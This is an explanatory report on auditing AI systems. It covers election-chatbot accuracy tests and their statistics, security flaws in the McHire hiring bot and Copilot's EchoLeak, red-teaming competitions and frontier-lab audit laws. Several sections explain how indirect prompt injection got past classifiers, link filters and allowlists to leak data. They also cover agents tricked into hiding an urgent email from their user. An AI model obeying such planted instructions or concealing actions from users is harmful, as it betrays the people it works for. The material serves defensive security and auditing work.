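Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good hired the firm Dewey Digital to test seven products: the four from the broadcasters' study, Anthropic's Claude, and two AI features of Google Search. Gardner (2026), the nonprofit's founder, reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the testers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races.

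In an October sample of answers about voting logistics, 13.9 per cent contained an inaccurate or outdated fact. The share was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. If all seven products supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7 per cent. Of all the answers, 5.9 per cent could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

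In Spanish, 32 per cent of the voting questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. An error rate calculated only from completed answers would not reflect this difference.

The announcement gives no sample size for the October figures. With 100 answers per product, Claude's rate of one in three would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and chance could explain the gap between Claude and Copilot. With 1,000 answers each, the margin would be about 3 points, and chance would not explain that gap. The gap between Claude and ChatGPT is too large for chance to explain at either sample size.

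Other audits from 2026 produced quite different figures. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the disinformation research group ISD, found that 29 per cent of replies to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but that 12 per cent could meaningfully mislead. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36 per cent of election answers from four chatbots, including xAI's Grok. These studies used different products, questions and definitions of an error, so their figures cannot be combined into a trend.

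### Which version did the testers reach?

Gardner does not say in the announcement whether the testers used the products' public websites or their developer interfaces, a choice that could affect the error rates.

A developer interface lets a programmer send text to a model and receive its reply, with few additions. On the website, the company adds hidden instructions, decides when the model searches the web, filters some requests and may display official information beside the reply. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would show voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press. A tester who used only the developer interface might not see either.

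An error rate measured through a chatbot's developer interface may not apply to its website. To check, a tester can send the same questions to both on the same day and publish a separate error rate for each. The developer interface is still worth testing because other companies build products on it, and their users may get none of the website's safeguards.

The date of a chatbot's answer matters as much as the interface used to get it. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced in mid-October that it would add Democracy Works' data to Claude. Answers from the start and end of that month may therefore have come from products with different features.

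Testers had faced the same problem in 2024. About 50 election officials, journalists and other experts graded five models through their developer interfaces and rated half of the replies inaccurate. In an article for the Las Vegas Sun, the organisers acknowledged that these interfaces sometimes give different answers from the websites. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* notes that OpenAI had promised to direct voters to CanIVote.org, but none of the replies collected from GPT-4 mentioned the site. That is a fair criticism of the model, but it does not show whether the ChatGPT website kept the promise.

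An auditor should record whether each reply came from a website, an app or a developer interface. They should also record the date and time, the model's name if the product displays it, the type of account, the language and location, whether web search was on, and any settings the tester changed. A screenshot helps too, because links and official notices may not appear in the text of the reply.

### How repeated outside sampling works

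Auditors repeat their tests because the results go out of date when the product changes. Asking the same questions each time makes the scores easier to compare, but a developer who knows the questions can fix those answers without improving others. The right answer may also change, for example when a state moves a registration deadline, so graders need to judge each reply by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, as the broadcasters' journalists did.

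Fresh questions cover new events and are harder to prepare for than fixed ones, but they may differ in difficulty. A sensible audit includes both kinds, reports their scores separately and keeps some of the fixed questions secret.

*How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) describes the largest project of this type, in which researchers put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models and collected over 16 million replies. The answers shifted both when companies updated their models and when the campaign changed. For instance, after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as a candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent". The researchers cautioned that Harris's entry did not necessarily cause the shift (Fortune, 2025). Auditors can look for the cause by including questions that the event could not affect. If those answers change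 at the same time, a model update is the more likely explanation.

**Agreement between graders.** Two people should grade at least some of the same replies independently. Suppose they each grade 200. Both call 30 faulty and 140 sound, one grader alone calls another 10 faulty, and the other grader alone calls another 20 faulty. They agree on 170 replies, or 85 per cent. But one grader finds fault with 20 per cent of replies and the other with 25 per cent, so they would agree on 65 per cent by luck (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75). A measure called Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

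κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A kappa of 0 means that graders agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they agree perfectly. A kappa of 0.57 suggests that the grading guide needs clearer rules before anyone uses it to compare products whose scores differ by a few points. Auditors can also use kappa to check how well a model judge agrees with human graders.

**Confidence intervals.** The broadcasters found a significant problem in 36 per cent of ChatGPT's 678 replies. The usual formula for a 95 per cent interval gives this margin:

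1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 678) = 0.036

The interval runs from about 32 to 40 per cent. Copilot's 37 per cent is well inside it, so the study gives no reason to rank ChatGPT above Copilot.

Even this interval is too narrow if it is meant to cover news questions in general. The formula treats the 678 replies as independent, but they answer only 30 questions, with about 23 replies to each, and a hard question tends to cause errors in many of its replies. If the correlation between replies to the same question were 0.05, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 22 × 0.05, or 2.1. The 678 replies would then carry as much information as about 320 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 31 and 41 per cent. Adding questions would narrow the interval faster than having more broadcasters ask the same 30.

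**Comparison across dates.** Suppose a company reports that it has fixed its chatbot's election answers. An auditor needs about 1,030 independent answers in each wave of testing to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 14 to 10 per cent, by the formula used earlier for hiring prompts. Asking the same questions in both waves usually reduces that number, as pairing résumés does. Graders can become stricter or more lenient between waves. To check for this, the auditor can mix some old replies into the new batch, without dates, and see whether they get the same grades as before.

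Outside testers who sample a chatbot's answers may not get the answers that real users get, and better statistics cannot remove this limit. A new account with no history represents only one kind of user. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu describes a research team that is studying how answers differ between users and considers it too early to draw definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy.

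### Monitoring from inside

A company that runs a chatbot can examine real conversations, but to make use of them it needs a log of each prompt and reply, the time, the product version, the passages the search retrieved, any filter that was triggered and any user rating.

Developers often log too little for an audit. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 open-source machine-learning projects, all of which showed some concern for issues such as fairness or privacy. Their developers logged measures of performance, but not of fairness, privacy or explainability. The paper also distinguishes continuous monitoring, which managers use to run a system, from continuous auditing, in which internal auditors repeatedly assess risks and controls.

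Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports some results of the company's own monitoring, based on 250,000 conversations from a single week. On the company's consumer app in the United States, about 5.75 per cent of conversations touched on politics or social issues, and 0.51 per cent were specifically about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 per cent, and requests that broke the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002 per cent.

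That last share is tiny and rests on little evidence. If it applies to the whole sample, it amounts to about five conversations, a count that chance could plausibly produce if the true average were anywhere from about 2 to 12. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to study rare abuse, though it works well for measuring common uses.

Companies therefore also run automated classifiers, programs that label conversations by topic or flag possible violations. If a classifier found all five violations but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless conversations, it would flag about 255 of the 250,000, and only 2 per cent of those would be real violations. People have to review the flagged conversations before the company counts violations or suspends accounts. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged ones to learn what the classifier misses.

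User complaints can reveal problems that classifiers were not built to detect. But a voter who believes a wrong deadline has no reason to complain, at least until it is too late. Similarly, job applicants in New York seldom knew they had grounds to complain about a hiring tool.

An alert threshold sets how large a change in these figures must be before someone investigates. For example, if reviewers grade 400 voting answers a day and normally find 20 wrong, or 5 per cent, chance moves that count by about 4 on a typical day. The company might therefore set the alarm at 34, which is above normal by roughly three times that variation. If the error rate doubled to 10 per cent, the alarm would have about an 86 per cent chance of sounding on the first day. If the rate rose only to 6 per cent, it would sound on about one day in 40. The company could catch such a rise sooner by adding up small daily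 excesses, as some monitors for drift in predictive models do.

Thresholds based on raw counts fail when usage changes. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5 per cent of American conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in the earlier week. Complaints about voting answers could have risen tenfold without any decline in accuracy. The company needs to track the complaint rate to judge quality and the complaint count to know how many people a fault affects.

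Privacy limits how far auditors can examine these conversations, which can reveal a person's health or politics. European law gives special protection to data about political opinions. A company can remove names, restrict which staff may read conversations, delete logs after a set time and publish only totals. Each of these steps protects users but leaves auditors with less evidence. For example, once the company has deleted a conversation, an auditor cannot check how the classifier labelled it.

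The monitoring can also fail without anyone outside noticing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its risk report. An outside tester who asked Claude dangerous questions on the public website could not have discovered the gap. Companies should log whether each safeguard ran as well as what it flagged, because a classifier that is off and a week with no violations both produce zero alerts.

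### What each side can see

Only the company knows what people ask and how often. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Gardner's nonprofit had focused on candidates for Congress and governor, so its test largely missed the contests in which voters relied on Claude most. The company can also follow long conversations, compare versions before and after an update, and trace a wrong answer to the passage that caused it.

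Outsiders can compare competing products by asking them the same questions, which no company can do from its own logs. They can also use a stricter definition of error than a company would, and publish results it would prefer to withhold. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that policymakers and the public need continuing monitoring to understand how AI affects politics and have a say in it. A company's own reports cannot fully meet that need, because the company decides what to measure and what to release. For example, Anthropic's figures on topics show how people used Claude, but not how often its answers were right.

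Outsiders' tests of accuracy would be more useful if combined with company data on what users ask. Suppose outsiders find errors in 5 per cent of answers about registration and 20 per cent of answers about ballot measures. With equal numbers of questions on each topic, the overall error rate is 12.5 per cent. If the company disclosed that users ask about registration four times as often as ballot measures, the estimated error rate for users would be 8 per cent. Researchers would still have to ask voters whether they acted on a wrong answer, since neither the outsiders nor the company would know what users did after the conversation ended.

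## Security reviews of a hiring chatbot and an office assistant

A security review looks for failures that someone could cause on purpose, whereas the tests of chatbots' answers about news and voting counted mistakes that happen in ordinary use. In 2025, outside researchers found serious flaws in two widely used products. Ordinary software faults let strangers read job applicants' records in a hiring chatbot, and an outsider could use an email to make an office assistant give away a company's files.

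### McHire

About 90 per cent of McDonald's franchisees use McHire, a recruitment site run by the software company Paradox.ai. Its chatbot, Olivia, asks applicants for their contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. In mid-2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry saw complaints online about the bot's nonsensical answers and spent a few hours examining the site.

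*Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, describes how security researchers gained access to job applicants' records through a hiring chatbot's website. They guessed the login of a forgotten test account, which had "123456" as both username and password. The account made them administrators of a fictitious restaurant, so they could see how the site fetched an applicant's record by its number. When they requested a different number, the site returned a stranger's record without checking whether their account was allowed to see it.

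The researchers' test application was numbered just above 64 million, so they concluded that the site had exposed the data of more than 64 million applicants, including names, phone numbers and addresses. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) acknowledges the flaw but says that most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal information. If so, fewer than half the reported number of people were exposed, though probably still millions.

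The known harm was small. The researchers downloaded seven records, five of which identified someone, and Paradox.ai says that nobody else had used the test account since 2019. McDonald's also stressed that the researchers had viewed only five records, according to Communications of the ACM. But the missing check affected other accounts too, so to rule out earlier misuse, Paradox.ai would have had to search its logs for any restaurant account that fetched another restaurant's applicants. Its statement doesn't mention such a search.

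The password stopped working less than two hours after the researchers reported it on 30 June, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that the problems were fully fixed. The fix had to cover more than the password, because anyone with a legitimate restaurant login could also have read other restaurants' records. The researchers had found no public contact for reporting flaws and had to email people at random. The company has since promised a contact address and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

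A basic access test, in which the tester logs in as one restaurant and requests another restaurant's applicants, would have found the missing check. A list of accounts sorted by last login date would have exposed the test account. Paradox.ai's penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, missed the flaw. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the company had also passed two security audits by February 2019, which the company explained by saying it did not hold its contractors to its own standards at the time.

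Krebs on Security also found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's personal device in June 2025. At one time, the developer had used the same seven-digit password for accounts at several large clients. Paradox.ai said few of the stolen passwords still worked. A review limited to the company's own computers would have missed this risk.

Carroll and Curry tried prompt injection on the hiring chatbot, Olivia, but it failed, apparently because Olivia could only choose from preset replies. Testing the chatbot alone would have made the system seem more secure than it was.

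### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats, using the same retrieval method as most applications in Singapore's pilot. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak, which let an outsider exploit this process by sending an employee one email.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how an outsider could steal confidential information by emailing an employee who used Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, its search could retrieve the outsider's email together with internal documents. The model would then follow instructions in the email and put confidential information into a web address in its reply. The application contacted that address automatically, which sent the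 information to the attacker without anyone clicking. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never uses the assistant and only writes something that it will read.

Three defences failed. A classifier that detects malicious instructions missed the email because the wording seemed to address a human reader. A filter that removes links to outside websites missed a less common link format. The application also limited which websites it would contact, but its approved list included a Microsoft service that forwarded requests elsewhere.

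An attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context, including retrieved files and the employee's earlier conversations. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. Microsoft finished repairing its servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. Customers did not need to install anything, but Ravia knew of no setting they could have used to prevent the attack.

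*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack on the office assistant the first known prompt injection that could steal data from a working product without the user clicking a link. This is true only in a narrow sense, since Willison, in a blog post, describes the attack as an extended version of ones that required a click and had already been seen in a dozen products. Reviewers could therefore have started from those known attacks and checked whether the application would load an outside address by itself.

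### How a security review works

**Assets and permissions.** Reviewers first list what an attacker might want, such as applicants' records, and who or what has access to it. The list should include contractors, old accounts and the application itself. Copilot could read everything that the employee using it could read, so its permissions were as broad as those of its most senior user.

Reviewers then draw a diagram of every route by which text enters the system and data leaves it, and mark the routes that outsiders control. A diagram of Copilot would show that anyone with an email account can get text to the model, that internal files feed into the same model, and that data can leave for the internet through the model's reply. Reviewers can see that this arrangement is dangerous without writing an attack.

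Reviewers check passwords, access rights, logs and outdated components as they would in any other program. These checks would have caught both McHire faults, and they matter for language models too. EchoLeak's last step, for example, depended on the list of approved websites, an ordinary web setting.

Weaknesses specific to the model depend on what it takes in and what it can do, so a fraud-scoring model and an office assistant need different tests.

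| Type of system | Weakness | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | Altered inputs | A thief splits one large payment into ten small ones to keep the fraud score low | Make small changes to known fraud cases and look for sharp drops in the score |
| Predictive model | Poisoned training data | Spammers mark their own messages as genuine, and the filter later learns from those labels | Trace who can add or label records, then retrain without the doubtful ones |
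| Predictive model | Copying the model | A competitor sends thousands of queries and trains its own model on the scores | Build a copy from a limited number of queries and measure how often it agrees |
| Predictive model | Revealing who was in the data | The model is unusually confident about people it was trained on | Compare its confidence on training records and on similar new ones |
| Language-model application | Prompt injection | A résumé contains hidden text that tells the model to recommend the applicant | Plant harmless instructions in every source the application reads |
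| Language-model application | Leakage | An assistant shows a junior employee the salary list | Ask for marked confidential text from an account with few rights |
| Language-model application | Misuse of tools | An assistant that was asked to summarise an email also forwards it | Compare each action with what the task required |

An attacker can sometimes copy a model with few queries. In a common kind of credit model, the log-odds of default are a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With 20 inputs there are 21 unknown numbers, and an attacker can calculate them all from 21 well-chosen queries if the model returns exact probabilities. If it returns only "approve" or "refuse", the attacker needs far more queries.

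Membership in the training data matters when it reveals something private. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a person was in the data learns that the person has HIV. Suppose the model makes very confident predictions for 80 per cent of its training records and 40 per cent of other records. If half the people an attacker is curious about were in the data, a very confident prediction raises the chance that a particular person was in it from 50 to 67 per cent.

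The two groups of attacks overlap, because a language model can also learn from poisoned data and repeat private text from its training. Prompt injection, however, only works on a model that follows instructions in text, which a credit model that takes 20 numbers does not. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between instructions and material it should only read. A language model that scores résumés is therefore open to prompt injection, even though it outputs a score as a predictive model does.

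### Severity, repair and retesting

Security teams commonly rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it can do. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists two scores for EchoLeak. Microsoft's was 9.3, or "critical", and that of the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5, or "high". Both rated ease of exploitation at 3.9. But Microsoft judged that an attacker could also alter some data and could reach beyond the faulty component. These judgements raise the impact figure, and the second also multiplies the total by 1.08:

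Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.3

National Vulnerability Database: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft's view of the flaw's reach seems better, since an outsider's email could cause the assistant to disclose internal files. A reviewer should record assumptions about a flaw's reach beside its score, because they can determine which flaw the company repairs first.

After a repair, testers repeat the original attack, try variations and check that legitimate tasks still work. Reddy and Gujral recommend turning every failure into a permanent test that runs after each change. As with tests of accuracy, a report that no attack succeeded should include the sample size.

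Testers should also look for other routes to the same damage. Retesting Copilot with the EchoLeak email would not have found SearchLeak, a chain of three faults in Copilot's enterprise search that the security firm Varonis disclosed in June 2026. The Next Web reports that an attacker could have stolen emails, calendar entries and files if the victim clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft address. Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

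### What red-teaming competitions found

Companies now also invite the public to attack their models, because a small internal team tries only the attacks it can think of. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping for a customer or handling medical records, and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

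The attackers succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions with indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material that the model will read, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the figures were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. A company that tests only what users might type will therefore miss the more dangerous kind of attack. The overall success rate was 12.7 per cent when counted by session, but only about 3.4 per cent when counted by attempt.

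A second competition covered only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the model to mark an email about an urgent contract as read and leave it out of a summary.

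Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. More capable models were not reliably safer, so a buyer can't infer security from a model's scores on other tests. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, and one template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

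These rates do not predict how often real attacks succeed. The competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. But they had only one turn, so they could not adapt to the model's response within a conversation. The organisers also had an interest in the results, since the paper's authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets.

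The result also depends heavily on which attacks the tester counts, so a vendor could quote any of three rates for Opus 4.5. The rate was 0.5 per cent across all attempts, including weak ones, and 2.5 per cent when Dziemian and colleagues used only attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7 per cent in a separate Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks.

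### Why a low failure rate can still be serious

An attacker can try again, and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 4.9 per cent for 10 attempts, 39 per cent for 100 and 99 per cent for 1,000. Sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing. An error rate of 0.5 per cent might be excellent for a chatbot that answers questions about leave, because the errors affect a few users by chance. But an attacker can keep searching for an input that makes the system fail, and a single success may expose a whole mailbox.

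Published results show how far real attempts depart from this formula. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a comparison from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. VentureBeat gives figures for the earlier Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The table compares these results and The Decoder's figures with the formula's predictions.

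| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. In every row, the formula predicts more successes than the testers measured, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks work 5 per cent of the time in a tenth of situations and never in the rest, for an average of 0.5 per cent. From that average, the formula predicts a 39 per cent chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. If all 100 attempts are made in one randomly chosen situation, the chance is only about 10 per cent. It is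 39 per cent if each attempt is made in a different situation. Emailing many employees once may therefore work better than emailing one employee repeatedly.

The formula also doesn't include the effect of attackers learning from their failures. In the 2026 competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts and did not level off.

The setting in which a model is used can affect its security more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that 57.1 per cent of attacks in the graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts, even with safeguards on. A company that uses the model to operate a web browser would learn little from the coding result.

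Newer models resist attacks better. The rate at which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. Rates for rival models in the same comparison ranged from 16.5 per cent for Muse Spark to 43.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Schneier still thinks prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

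### Limiting what a deceived system can do

Even if some attacks will always succeed, a company can limit the damage. Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. EchoLeak required all three. If the designers remove one of them, the theft fails even when the model follows every one of the attacker's instructions.

Reddy and Gujral suggest several ways to do this. An assistant could answer from internal documents by default and read outside email only when the employee asks it to. The application could refuse to load images from unapproved addresses, or ask the employee before it contacts an outside service. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so their assessment of which measure would block which step is theoretical. The measures also have drawbacks. A salesperson may want one answer that draws on both a customer's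 email and the company's price list, and employees who see a confirmation box 50 times a day will probably stop reading it.

Adding more filters is less dependable, because attackers can work on them one after another until they have a way past each, as EchoLeak's discoverers did with Microsoft's defences. If three independent filters each caught 90 per cent of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three, but only if attacks arrived at random. Aim Security, which sells filters, recommended them as the remedy.

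Blocking the channels through which data can leave a system prevents theft but not sabotage. The model that hid an urgent email from its user sent nothing outside the company. To prevent sabotage, designers also have to restrict the model's actions, for instance by letting an assistant draft replies but not delete messages or mark them as read. Dziemian and colleagues recommend keeping untrusted text away from the part of a system that selects its actions. In a hiring system, a model without access to tools could read each résumé and fill in a fixed form, and a separate program could use only the form. A manipulated résumé could then corrupt the entries in its own form but not alter another applicant's record.

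A reviewer can test such limits without inventing a clever attack by temporarily replacing the model with a short program that carries out whatever an attacker's text requests. The reviewer then checks which files the program can read, where it can send them and what it can change. These permissions usually work the same way every time, so checking them does not take thousands of attempts.

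## Audits of the companies that build the most capable models

Each audit described so far examined one product or model. Audits of the companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models, also examine how the company decides that a model is safe to release, who could copy the model's weights, what the company's staff use the model for, and whether the company's safeguards run when they should.

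Brundage and colleagues recommend this wider scope because an auditor who tests only one component can draw a false conclusion about the whole, a mistake they call an abstraction error. For example, Anthropic's filtering of contractors' chats lapsed for 11 months. Outside tests of Claude could not reveal this, but an auditor with Anthropic's records of where and when each filter ran could have found it.

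Harm can also come from a model the company never releases, for instance if someone steals it or staff give it too much control over internal systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its software. They list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or user data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

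### The audit that Illinois will require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York also regulate these companies but have no comparable requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

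The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires audits only of developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with revenue of $100 million could train a model above the computing threshold without an audit, but would still have to publish a basic report on each model it released.

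From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights, how it responds to incidents and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The act concerns catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Most of the social effects that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider would fall outside this definition.

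The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these duties, including a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the act lets each company set its own danger thresholds. One company could promise extra safeguards once a model can give a beginner useful help with a biological weapon, another only once a model can match an expert, and both could pass. Any audit against a policy that the company wrote itself has this weakness. Still, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty, whereas New York City's hiring law doesn't penalize an employer for the impact ratio it publishes, however bad.

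Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. In the report, the auditor must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and explain the methods and information behind the conclusions. The lead auditor must sign the report.

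The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and forbid copying. The act does not mention computing power or queries to the model. If companies take "materials" to mean only documents, an auditor could confirm that a company had tested a model for dangerous capabilities but could not repeat the test.

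The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the company can redact that version too, so the auditor may be the only outsider to see all the evidence.

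Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that needs an audit, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, so no audits have been published that would show how well the act works.

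### The White House accord and a federal bill

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord expects of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

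- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

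The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though it allows that laws might eventually follow. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

An outside auditor under the accord is supposed to find out whether a company's internal controls work, which is harder than what Illinois requires. A company could follow its published framework exactly and still have a monitor that misses most dangerous behaviour. An Illinois auditor would have to describe that company's internal controls but could still report compliance. The accord also specifies who on the board receives the auditor's findings, which Illinois does not require.

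The pact is much vaguer about the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. The criticism is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them. The Illinois act shows that legislators can write at least basic rules on independence. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to decide how far their own oversight extends. A company could therefore hire an excellent auditor but ask it to examine only the company's strongest control.

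Congress may replace some of this with federal law. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would set up federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites it as a proposal to require audits of frontier companies. The Illinois act lets a developer meet its duties by complying with a federal law that the state has designated, but only if that law requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. A weaker federal law would leave the Illinois audit requirement in place unless Congress also overrode state law.

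### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that a company's safeguards work after looking at very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the company.

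Suppose a company says it scans all internal use of its models for misuse. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the scanner and accept the company's account of where it runs. The result would justify believing that the scanner works, if the company's account is accurate. At AAL-2, the auditor would see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. The auditor might compare the scanner's logs with records of every model in use and interview the engineers. That would justify some confidence in how the company uses the scanner, as well as in the scanner itself.

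An AAL-3 auditor would check still more assumptions, and might collect the usage records directly instead of asking the company for them. At AAL-4, the auditor must be able to rule out material deception, so the evidence would have to show that the company had not falsified its records or hidden a second set of models.

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best current practice and want it to be the minimum for all frontier AI. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so under this scheme no current audit can rule out that a company has seriously deceived its auditor.

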